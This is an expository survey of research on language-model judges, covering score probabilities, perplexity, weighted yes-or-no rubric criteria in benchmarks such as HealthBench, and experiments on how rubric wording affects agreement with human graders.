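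*JudgeMoE*, a more recent paper, reports similar results for small open models. Its judges received a short task description, a criterion and an instruction to return only a score. In most of the usable runs, the probability-weighted mean score correlated better with human scores than the most likely score did.

### The 2024 perplexity study

None of those results shows that the instructions themselves should be short. Wang, Zhang and Choi's prompts, for instance, still list seven qualities, from helpfulness to ethicality. The best-known evidence on that point is older. In August 2024, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, varied how much judges were told about the grading. They used eight datasets with human grades on 34 criteria, and compared three prompts:

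- The generic prompt asked for the quality of the response from 1 to 5.
- The criterion prompt added the name of one criterion, such as "Logicality", without defining it.
- The full-rubric prompt added a definition of the criterion and a description of each score.

They also tried a measure that uses no grading prompt at all. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. For an answer of $N$ tokens, where $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after reading the task and the tokens before it, perplexity is

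$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A lower perplexity means a more predictable text, and the researchers tested whether people rated more predictable texts higher. The table gives the average correlation with human grades.

| Model | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric | Perplexity |
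|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4-Turbo, but the rest of the rubric added almost nothing. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone. The two smallest models in the table, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, did benefit from the full rubric, though Mistral's perplexity still matched human judgments better than any of its scores. Prometheus-2's perplexity also matched human judgments better than its scores did (0.333 against 0.266), even though the model was trained specifically to grade with rubrics.

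The averages combine criteria with very different results. Perplexity did best on writing quality, where its correlation with human grades was 0.51, against 0.44 for prompting. It was nearly useless for judging whether a conversational reply was grounded in the information supplied, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Full rubrics helped most with less common tasks. On one set of generated stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. On a collection of reasoning problems, it rose from 0.294 to 0.349 to 0.392.

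This is much stronger evidence for using short prompts to judge familiar qualities, such as fluency, than for using them in general. If predictability alone matches people's fluency ratings better than the judge's scores do, a judge could agree with people about fluency just by favouring text that resembles its training data, so its agreement wouldn't show that it had followed the instructions.

The models in the study are now old, and researchers have since examined its two findings separately. Liu, James and colleagues compared their plain prompt with a rubric-style wording, using two small judges, three datasets and two scales. The rubric wording did worse in all 12 combinations, lowering the average correlation with human scores from 0.323 to 0.228. The comparison tested phrasing with small models, so it is weak evidence against using a carefully written rubric with a strong judge.

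Wang, Song and colleagues used perplexity more narrowly, to choose between the two verdicts a judge gives when it sees a pair of answers in each order. They counted how often the verdicts on four answers were inconsistent, for instance with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. For GPT-4o, choosing by perplexity cut the rate from 11.7% to 4.5%, and summing the verdict probabilities from the two orders instead cut it to 2.8%.

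### When the probabilities are unavailable

People who run an open model on their own computers can see all of its probabilities, but users of commercial models see only what the provider returns. OpenAI's newer models return less than its older ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) checked which OpenAI models could serve as judges with this method. The base GPT-5 family returned no log-probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra rejected the request. Models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 returned at most five tokens at each position, down from twenty in the previous generation. Five tokens can leave out much of the distribution on a 0–100 scale, and can make a refusal look the same as a reply with a usable score further down the list. The OpenAI judges that the study evaluated include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so using this method can mean giving up the strongest available judge.

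Enforcing an output format can also make the probabilities unavailable. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that both models returned an empty list of probabilities whenever the request enforced a JSON format. Many programs rely on that format to find the score.

A reasoning mode can also hide a judge's uncertainty, even when the provider returns probabilities. Suppose a judge detects a factual error in four runs out of ten and gives a 4, but misses it in the other six and gives an 8, each time with near certainty. The score distribution in each run is narrow, and the uncertainty is visible only across runs. This is probably why even a short written explanation narrowed the score distributions that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured.

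The usual substitute for reading probabilities is to ask the judge several times and average the scores. Murugadoss and colleagues took 20 samples for each grade, at a temperature of 0.3. At temperature 1, the average of 20 scores for answer A in the earlier example would typically be within about 0.1 of the true mean of 7.45. Lower temperatures favour the most likely score, so at 0.3 the expected average for A would be about 7.34. Sampling also works with a reasoning mode, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning, but then the user pays for 20 long outputs instead of one token.

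A bare score also gives an auditor nothing to check. An auditor can't tell from a mean of 7.45 whether the judge overlooked a missing safety warning or saw it was missing and thought that minor. Asking for reasons afterwards only partly fixes this because, as Wang, Zhang and Choi note, the explanation leaves out the case for the other scores. They suggest generating several explanations, each starting from a different possible score. For answer A, that would produce one defence of a 7 and another of an 8, which a person could compare with the answer.

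## The case for yes-or-no criteria with a computed total

Some builders never ask the judge for an overall grade. They give it many small questions, each with a yes-or-no answer, and ordinary code turns the verdicts into a score. For the household-repair service, the prompt might be:

> You will read a question about a household repair, an answer to it, and one criterion. Decide whether the answer meets the criterion.
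>
> If the criterion has several parts, the answer must contain all of them. Anything listed after "such as" is only an example. If the criterion describes a fault, reply MET when the answer has that fault.
>
> Question: {question}  
> Answer: {answer}  
> Criterion: {criterion}
>
> Reply with MET or NOT_MET.

The program sends this prompt once for each criterion on a list, though some builders send the whole list in one call to save money.

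A judge that scores an answer out of 10 has to notice what the answer contains, decide how much each thing matters, and place the result on a scale. With yes-or-no criteria, it only has to notice what the answer contains. The person who writes the criteria sets their weights in advance, and the same weights apply to every answer, whichever model is judging. An auditor who doubts a total can check the verdicts behind it against the answer. If people disagree about the weights, the builder can change them and recompute every score without calling the judge again.

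Random errors also affect the total less when there are many criteria. Suppose a judge gets each of 12 equally weighted criteria wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 48 criteria, it is about 4. Independence is a big assumption, because a judge that is too lenient on one criterion will usually be too lenient on many others.

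### HealthBench's scoring scheme

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, works this way. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one criterion that gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another takes off 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Among the questions they used, the median list had 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

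If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Only positive points count in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. Here is an invented list for a question about a dripping pipe under a sink:

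| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to turn off the water before loosening anything | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Explains how to find the leaking joint | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| Lists the tools needed | +3 | Met | +3 |
| Recommends glue as a permanent repair | −6 | Met | −6 |

The answer earns 4 of the 15 available points, or 0.27. Without the advice about glue, it would have earned 10 points, or 0.67, so one wrong verdict on that criterion would change the grade by 0.40. Averaging offsets individual errors much less when the list is short and the weights are large.

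A total can also fall below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding after treatment. The list gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help at once, deducts 10 for failing to do so, and gives 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The answer mentions fluids but meets no other positive criterion, so it earns 7 points and loses 10. Its total is −3 out of 25, which their code raises to 0. Leaving out the call for help lowers the total by 20 points, because the answer misses the 10-point reward and also takes the 10-point penalty. Without the penalty, it would have scored 0.28.

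Separate verdicts also give a more useful diagnosis than one grade. Agnoli and colleagues used the scheme on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, so omissions were a bigger problem than errors.

Researchers usually use macro F1 to measure how well a judge's verdicts match physicians' verdicts. The F1 for a verdict such as "met" combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common one. Guessing at random between two equally common verdicts gives about 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1.

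A model judge agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. On 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports similar results on 29,511 judgments, with 0.698 between Google's Gemma-4-31B and physicians, and 0.672 between physicians.

That standard is not very high, and even small questions leave room for judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreements but left 81.8% of the variation unexplained after allowing for differences between physicians and between criteria. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained variation comes from physicians being inconsistent in their own grading.

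Computing the total also doesn't make scores from different judges comparable. *MeditronFO* compared its own grades for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b with OpenAI's published grades, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Gemma as the judge, the model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark but 6.4 points lower on a subset built around criteria that physicians agreed on. Because these differences run in opposite directions, adding the same constant to all of one judge's scores can't correct them.

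### Allowing "partly met"

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Its benchmark has 2,593 criteria for 101 questions, with weights from −5 to 5. For each question, one person drafted the list of criteria, a second worked with the first to revise it, and a third reviewed the result.

Their judges could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied (for half the points) or not satisfied. Nine people graded the same 303 reports. Agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with all three verdicts and 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating answers any better, and the three agents they tested ranked in the same order under both schemes.

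The gap of nearly 20 points exaggerates the advantage of yes-or-no grading, however. Guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts, but only about 0.33 with three. If guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the average is about 0.46 with two verdicts and 0.32 with three, so the difference is smaller but still real. The researchers also never gave the judges a yes-or-no prompt. They merged two labels afterwards, which removes every disagreement between those two. A judge that has to choose between "met" and "not met" might classify the half-met cases differently than the merge did.

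Sharma and colleagues also tested changes to the wording of the criteria. Adding a few short examples in brackets to each criterion raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. They suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judges were using somewhat different criteria from the people, who had graded against the original text. This is a reason to be wary of asking a model to expand criteria.

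### RULERS

A judge that reads a general rubric afresh for every essay may interpret it differently each time. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a method called RULERS, which has three stages:

1. A model turns a human rubric into a fixed checklist, with 20 items in their tests, plus rules about evidence. The software stores it with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and uses the same checklist for every answer.
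2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies word-for-word quotations. Where possible, code checks that each quotation appears in the sentence the judge cites.
3. Code adjusts the results to the human scale, using 200 answers that people have already scored.

The items are therefore not strictly yes-or-no, but code still computes the grade. Suppose five items measure how well an essay is organised, and the judge marks them 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. That is 6 out of 10, so on a scale from 1 to 6 the essay gets 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 for organisation. A regression then combines the scores for different qualities. If the combined score is higher than 80% of those in the 200-answer sample, the program assigns the human score at the 80th percentile, so a judge that is always too harsh can still produce top grades.

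Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of their size. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. CheckEval, an earlier method that turns a rubric into checklist questions, scored higher when two Llama models judged summaries.

The other methods did not originally use the 200 human scores, so the researchers applied the same adjustment to them. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

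| Material | Direct score | CheckEval | Direct score, adjusted | CheckEval, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.274 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

The adjustment alone accounts for about a third of RULERS's advantage over direct scoring on the two essay datasets and over half on the other two. On summaries, the remaining lead over CheckEval is well within the margin of error. This control doesn't remove another advantage RULERS has, which is that its regression gets several scores for each answer and can estimate how much each one matters to people, whereas the other methods supply only a final score.

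CheckEval's own results show that a checklist is not always enough. Before adjustment, CheckEval beat direct scoring in only 9 of the 16 combinations, and it lost with all four judges on the essays by learners of English.

The quotations contributed little to accuracy. Removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, and some of those drops are no larger than the statistical error. The quotations are more useful to an auditor, who can go straight to the relevant passage. The automatic check confirms only that the quoted words appear in the answer, so someone still has to decide whether they justify the verdict.

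### Autorubric and the "cannot assess" verdict

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers most of these choices in one open-source program. A rubric can mix yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories, with positive or negative weights. The program sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, requires a short reason for every verdict, and can combine the votes of several judges. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

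A judge can also reply CANNOT_ASSESS when the answer doesn't contain enough information for a verdict. The user chooses whether to handle this with SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL or FAIL, and the choice can change the grade considerably. Suppose the judge can't tell whether the answer about the dripping pipe explains how to find the leaking joint, because the answer refers to a missing diagram. Skipping that criterion removes its 5 points from the denominator and gives 4/10, or 0.40, while counting it as zero gives the original 0.27. Skipping makes sense when the fault lies with the test material, but it can reward an answer for being vague.

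Rao and Callison-Burch tested the program on chemistry answers that people had graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdicts 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on human grades reached 86.8%, so a builder with enough training data will get better results from training a model than from a well-organised prompt.

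They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini grade the same deep research reports against 931 criteria. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth. Both ranked the three research systems in the same order, but Claude gave OpenAI's system a score of 0.620 and Gemini gave it 0.771.

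In a third test, on chatbot conversations, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding that yes-or-no criteria are always more reliable. Facts may be easier to judge than naturalness, and exact matches are harder when there are more levels. On the criteria with ordered levels, the judge was within one level of the reference label 85% to 93% of the time.

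Failed criteria can also guide revision. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small Llama model review scientific papers and scored its reviews against ten criteria. The reviews scored 0.47 when the model was given a vague one-line instruction. After another model used the list of failed criteria to rewrite the instruction, the score rose to 0.85, close to the 0.82 reached with an expert's instructions. When a second judge graded new reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74.

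### Who writes the criteria

Good lists take a lot of work to write. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. Reusing a general list takes less work, but it may not separate good answers from bad ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared five general HealthBench criteria, 37 more specific ones shared among questions, and the physicians' lists for individual questions. Judges using the individual lists were best at preferring a physician's answer to a bad one, while judges using coarser criteria often passed both. The test was easy for the individual lists, though, because a model had written each bad answer to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions.

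Dhole and Agichtein then had a model, Qwen3-14B, write the lists. Given only the question, it produced lists whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.426 with scores from the physicians' lists. Adding the physicians' lists for 20 random questions as examples raised the correlation to 0.466, and choosing similar questions instead raised it to 0.545.

One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' list includes advice for specific emergencies, and takes off 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour couldn't perform on herself. The model's list mostly contains general points about urgency and transfer to a hospital. All five of its negative criteria also wrongly deduct points for good behaviour. For example, one takes off 4 points when an answer "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. The positive criteria add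 up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an ideal answer that meets all ten scores 0 if they are applied literally. Mistakes like this may explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 on the model's lists and 0.366 on the physicians' own.

Examples from similar questions made the criteria more specific but also more repetitive. One criterion might reward advice to transfer the patient while another penalises leaving it out, which gives the same point extra weight. Physicians sometimes do this too, as in the haemophilia case, but they may intend the extra weight.

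The subject of the text being judged also matters. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models invent criteria for whole tasks and then had five models apply them, usually with numerical scores. On everyday dialogue, the judges' alpha was between 0.73 and 0.81 for criteria written by Llama and between 0.39 and 0.78 for those written by GPT-4o. On summaries of biomedical papers, it was between −0.11 and 0.18 for both sets, so the judges barely agreed. When the models used human-written criteria, their scores' correlations with human scores were between 0.77 and 0.82 on dialogue, but only between −0.09 and 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. The models seem to lack the knowledge to judge such summaries, whoever writes the criteria.

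Models do better when they can take the criteria from a reliable document. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. One model read published papers and extracted a research goal and 15 criteria from each, and another model kept the ten best criteria. Machine learning experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. The experts rated only the criteria they were shown, so their ratings give little information about what the lists left out.

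### Omissions, weights and strictness

A list of criteria only covers the problems its writer anticipated. Agnoli and colleagues found that 22.2% of AI Overviews contained a harmful or inaccurate claim when the physicians' list had anticipated one, but a harmful claim that nobody anticipated may not lower the score. They also found that an overview's accuracy score was unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements, and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. The physicians' criteria alone would not have revealed this. Adding a final open question, such as "Does the answer contain a serious error that the list doesn't cover?", would help, though it brings back some of the broad judgment that yes-or-no criteria are meant to avoid.

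Lists of criteria also favour long answers, which have more chances to meet each one. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer when they used the share of satisfied criteria as a training reward, so they capped the plans at 750 words. Experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but for feasibility in only 36%. The grading instructions covered cost and effort, but the researchers think the grading model judged both badly.

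The weights are judgments too, and adding points lets minor strengths make up for a serious fault. If the list for the dripping pipe had ten more criteria worth 3 points each and the answer met them all, its score would rise from 0.27 to 34/45, or 0.76, even though it recommends glue. A criterion outweighs all the lower ones combined only if its weight exceeds their sum, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A simpler solution is a separate rule that any answer with a dangerous fault fails.

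Builders can at least change the weights to test how much they matter, and can sometimes estimate them from human grades. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the missing weights for the chemistry answers from the teaching assistants' total marks. For three of the four questions, a weighted sum explained at least 98.5% of the variation in those marks.

A grader who must choose between "met" and "not met" also has to decide how strict to be, and the verdict doesn't show that decision. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts tended to mark a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. They passed 73.8% of criteria for the original model's plans and 79.8% for the trained model's. The automatic grader was stricter and failed a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for instance by being vague or poorly justified. When three leading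 models voted under the human study's guidelines, their kappa with the experts' consensus was only 0.297.

The researchers chose the harsher rule because they had found smaller models too lenient when grading criteria directly. A strict grader may give a more useful training signal than one that passes nearly everything. A builder who wants to match experts' grades should find out how those experts treat half-met criteria and put the same rule in the prompt, or split each criterion until an answer can't easily meet half of it.

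## Whether written criteria bring judges closer to people

People who write long rubrics or checklists expect written criteria to bring a judge's grades closer to human ones. Experiments mostly support this when the criteria fit the task, but the size of the gain varies a lot. Some edits to the instructions make judges agree with each other without bringing them closer to people.

### Removing the criteria

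Yamauchi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score BiGGen-Bench answers from 1 to 5, first with the full template and then with the criteria, the reference answer or both removed. Each judge scored every answer five times. The table shows how well the average of the five scores correlated with human scores, and how consistent the five scores were (Krippendorff's alpha).

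| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, repeatability | Llama, correlation with people | Llama, repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 and removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.028, but removing both lowered it by 0.179, far more than the sum. Without a reference answer, the criteria added 0.151, twice as much as with one. The criteria and the reference answer seem to give the judge some of the same information, probably because a judge that sees a full-marks answer can infer some of what counts. For comparison, averaging five scores instead of taking one at temperature 0 raised the correlation by 0.031, about as much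 as adding the reference answer to the criteria did.

The "no criteria" prompt still listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail for the judge to consider, so the experiment compares general qualities with criteria written for each question. It supports the prediction that specific criteria help more than general words. That may also explain why Murugadoss and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing from a full rubric once it had the criterion's name. A judge can apply a word like "fluency" without a full definition, but it can't work out what the person who wrote a particular tool-use task wanted to see.

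GPT-4o's repeatability hardly changed across these comparisons, so a builder who checked only whether the judge gave the same score twice would have had no reason to prefer the full template to the worst one. Criteria made its scores slightly more repeatable on EvalBiasBench, a set that includes answers designed to exploit judges' biases. Its alpha there was 0.865 with criteria and 0.839 without. However, those criteria encouraged low scores for the biased answers, and the researchers didn't report agreement with people on that set.

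They also tried deleting some of the level descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with people's scores, though describing all five did about as well. Apparently these judges could infer the middle of the scale from its ends. But the answers came from three fairly weak models, and the middle descriptions might matter more when most answers are neither terrible nor excellent.

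### Level descriptions in essay grading

Level descriptions should matter more in essay grading, because names such as "Emerging" and "Expanding" mean little by themselves. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) used 500 student essays that people had graded on six aspects of critical thinking, each with its own rubric. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two, repeating this until they had used every rubric for testing. They also varied whether the model saw the level descriptions and whether it had to justify its grade, covering all four combinations.

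| | Alpha with human grades | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| Justification only | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Level descriptions only | 0.318 | 0.279 |
| Both | 0.346 | 0.353 |

Without the descriptions, the model had only each rubric's name and a one-line definition, and its agreement with people was close to zero. Requiring a justification didn't make up for that. Once the model had the descriptions, justifications helped a little more. It isn't clear how, because the paper describes reasons coming before the grade, but its printed templates put the grade first.

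This was a small model the researchers had trained for the job, so the result may not apply to a strong model that receives only a prompt. Plenty of disagreement also remained even when GPT-5 saw the full descriptions. Without special training, it reached an alpha of 0.476.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that longer instructions can also reduce prompted models' agreement with human scores. Their short prompt gave the scale and, where relevant, the names of the qualities to grade. Their long prompt added the full rubric text. The judges gave each essay one overall grade on ASAP 2.0, but graded six qualities on ELLIPSE and three on DREsS. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

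| Judge | ASAP 2.0, short | ASAP 2.0, long | ELLIPSE, short | ELLIPSE, long | DREsS, short | DREsS, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
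| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

The full text helped every judge assign overall grades and slightly hurt every judge on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, the best judge got clearly worse, but the others barely changed or improved a little, so the evidence against long rubrics there comes mostly from one model. The long ELLIPSE prompt had 30 paragraphs, one for each of five levels of six qualities. Kucia and colleagues suspect that several sets of descriptions interfere with each other when they share a prompt. They didn't test grading one quality per call, which would have shown whether the problem was the amount of text or the number of things to grade at once.

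The long prompt also changed how strict the judges were. On ASAP 2.0, it moved Llama 3.1 70B's scores from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below. On ELLIPSE, where the writers were learning English, it made the same model harsher on four of the six qualities. The model's cohesion scores, for example, went from 0.12 points below people's to 0.55 below. The prompts left out the students' age and first language, which human raters often allow for, so the judge may have applied the descriptions of the top scores to learners as if they were native speakers.

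A steady offset like this is easy to detect. For nearly every combination of model, quality and prompt on ELLIPSE, five human-graded essays were enough to show that the judge was too harsh. A builder can then add the difference to the judge's scores, although this won't fix a judge that also ranks the essays in the wrong order.

### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, did test separate calls. They used three sets of school essays, each with human grades for four or five qualities such as organisation and word choice. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded the essays with three versions of the instructions. The first covered all the qualities in one call, the second used a separate call for each quality, and the third kept the separate calls but added background on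 the task and three graded essays (one strong, one middling and one weak). The human grades came from the original rubrics throughout.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of essays and subtracts the share that the judge and the person rank in opposite ways from the share they rank the same way, with an adjustment for ties. Averaging their results over the 13 combinations of essay set and quality gives:

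| Judge | All qualities in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The two judges benefited from different changes. Separate calls were significantly better for Llama on 11 of the 13 combinations and significantly worse on none. For GPT-4o, they were better on six and worse on four. Examples and context helped GPT-4o on all 13, most on conventions such as spelling and punctuation in the persuasive essays, where tau rose from 0.362 to 0.472. They made Llama significantly worse on three qualities of those essays. Adding examples is therefore reasonable to try, but a builder has to test it on the judge in question.

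Separate calls helped far more in their second test, which used InfoBench, a set of 250 model-written answers to 50 instructions. Three experts had answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each answer. Sending the whole list in one call saves money, but GPT-4o's tau with the experts was then only 0.167, compared with 0.464 with one call per question. Llama's rose from 0.166 to 0.445 with separate calls. In the single call, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes". Adding examples made almost no difference here, perhaps because their questions differed from the ones the judge had to answer.

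Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics reduce agreement, though their evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4o's overall grades agreed least with people's on the essay set with the most complicated overall rubric (0.437, against 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two). But that set also had a different task and younger students. A proper test would grade the same essays again with a simpler rubric.

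Their results on combining yes-or-no verdicts are easier to interpret. The InfoBench experts had also given each answer an overall grade from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's overall grades agreed more closely with the experts' grades (a tau of 0.536) than did the share of questions it answered "yes" to (0.474). That share counts every question equally, and the experts probably cared about some requirements more than others.

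The judge's agreement with human graders depended more on how far the graders agreed with each other than on any edit to the prompt. On InfoBench, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's tau with the average expert grade was 0.792 when all three experts had given the same grade, 0.559 when two had, and 0.220 when all three differed. Some of that gap arises because experts tend to agree on clear cases, which are also easier for a model, and because an average of three conflicting grades is an unreliable target. The pattern was weaker for essays, where it was significant in only one of the three sets. But all three experts differed on about a fifth of the InfoBench answers, and there is little point in rewording a judge's prompt to match them on those.

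### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Human grades are expensive, so it is tempting to repair a rubric without them. If several judges read the same clause differently, the clause is probably ambiguous, and a rewrite might fix it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used SummEval, part of HealthBench, and USR Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people have rated for qualities such as naturalness. The procedure had four steps:

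1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into small clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. The five judges graded a development sample and gave a separate verdict on each clause.
3. For each quality, code picked the clauses with the most disagreement, up to half of them and never more than five.
4. The editor rewrote each of those once, after reading the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Where possible, code attached examples on which all five judges had agreed.

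The judges then graded a fresh set of answers with the edited rubric. Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim tested whether choosing the disputed clauses mattered. As a control, they had the same editor rewrite an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and decided that a rise in inter-judge alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. The experiment took 129,770 requests.

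| Material and measure | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, alpha between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, Kendall's tau with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, alpha between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, macro F1 with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, alpha between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
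| USR, Spearman correlation with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised inter-judge alpha by 0.069, while control edits barely changed it. This suggests that disagreement between judges was a good way to find where they read the rubric differently. But agreement with the experts changed by only −0.007 (95% CI −0.037 to 0.021), which rules out a large improvement but not a small one or a modest loss.

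No result on the other two datasets met the criteria. On HealthBench, the edits changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 120 of the 799 graded items, so even a useful edit would have been hard to detect. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine planned tests.

Rewriting the disputed clauses left judges further from people than rewriting random ones did, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012 on the three datasets. All three confidence intervals include zero, the first only barely, so this is weak evidence at most. Asking the editor to rewrite the whole rubric without adding requirements changed human agreement by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Sharma and colleagues saw much more damage when a model expanded their criteria.

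Repeatability again followed a different pattern. On SummEval, the edits halved the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's repeat scores differed, from 10.2% to 5.1%, but raised it for Claude Opus 5.5 from 8.6% to 11.3%. The edits made the judges agree with each other more, made some less consistent with themselves, and had no clear effect on how well they matched people.

The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which is a weakness of the design because the rewrites may have suited judges from the editor's own model family.

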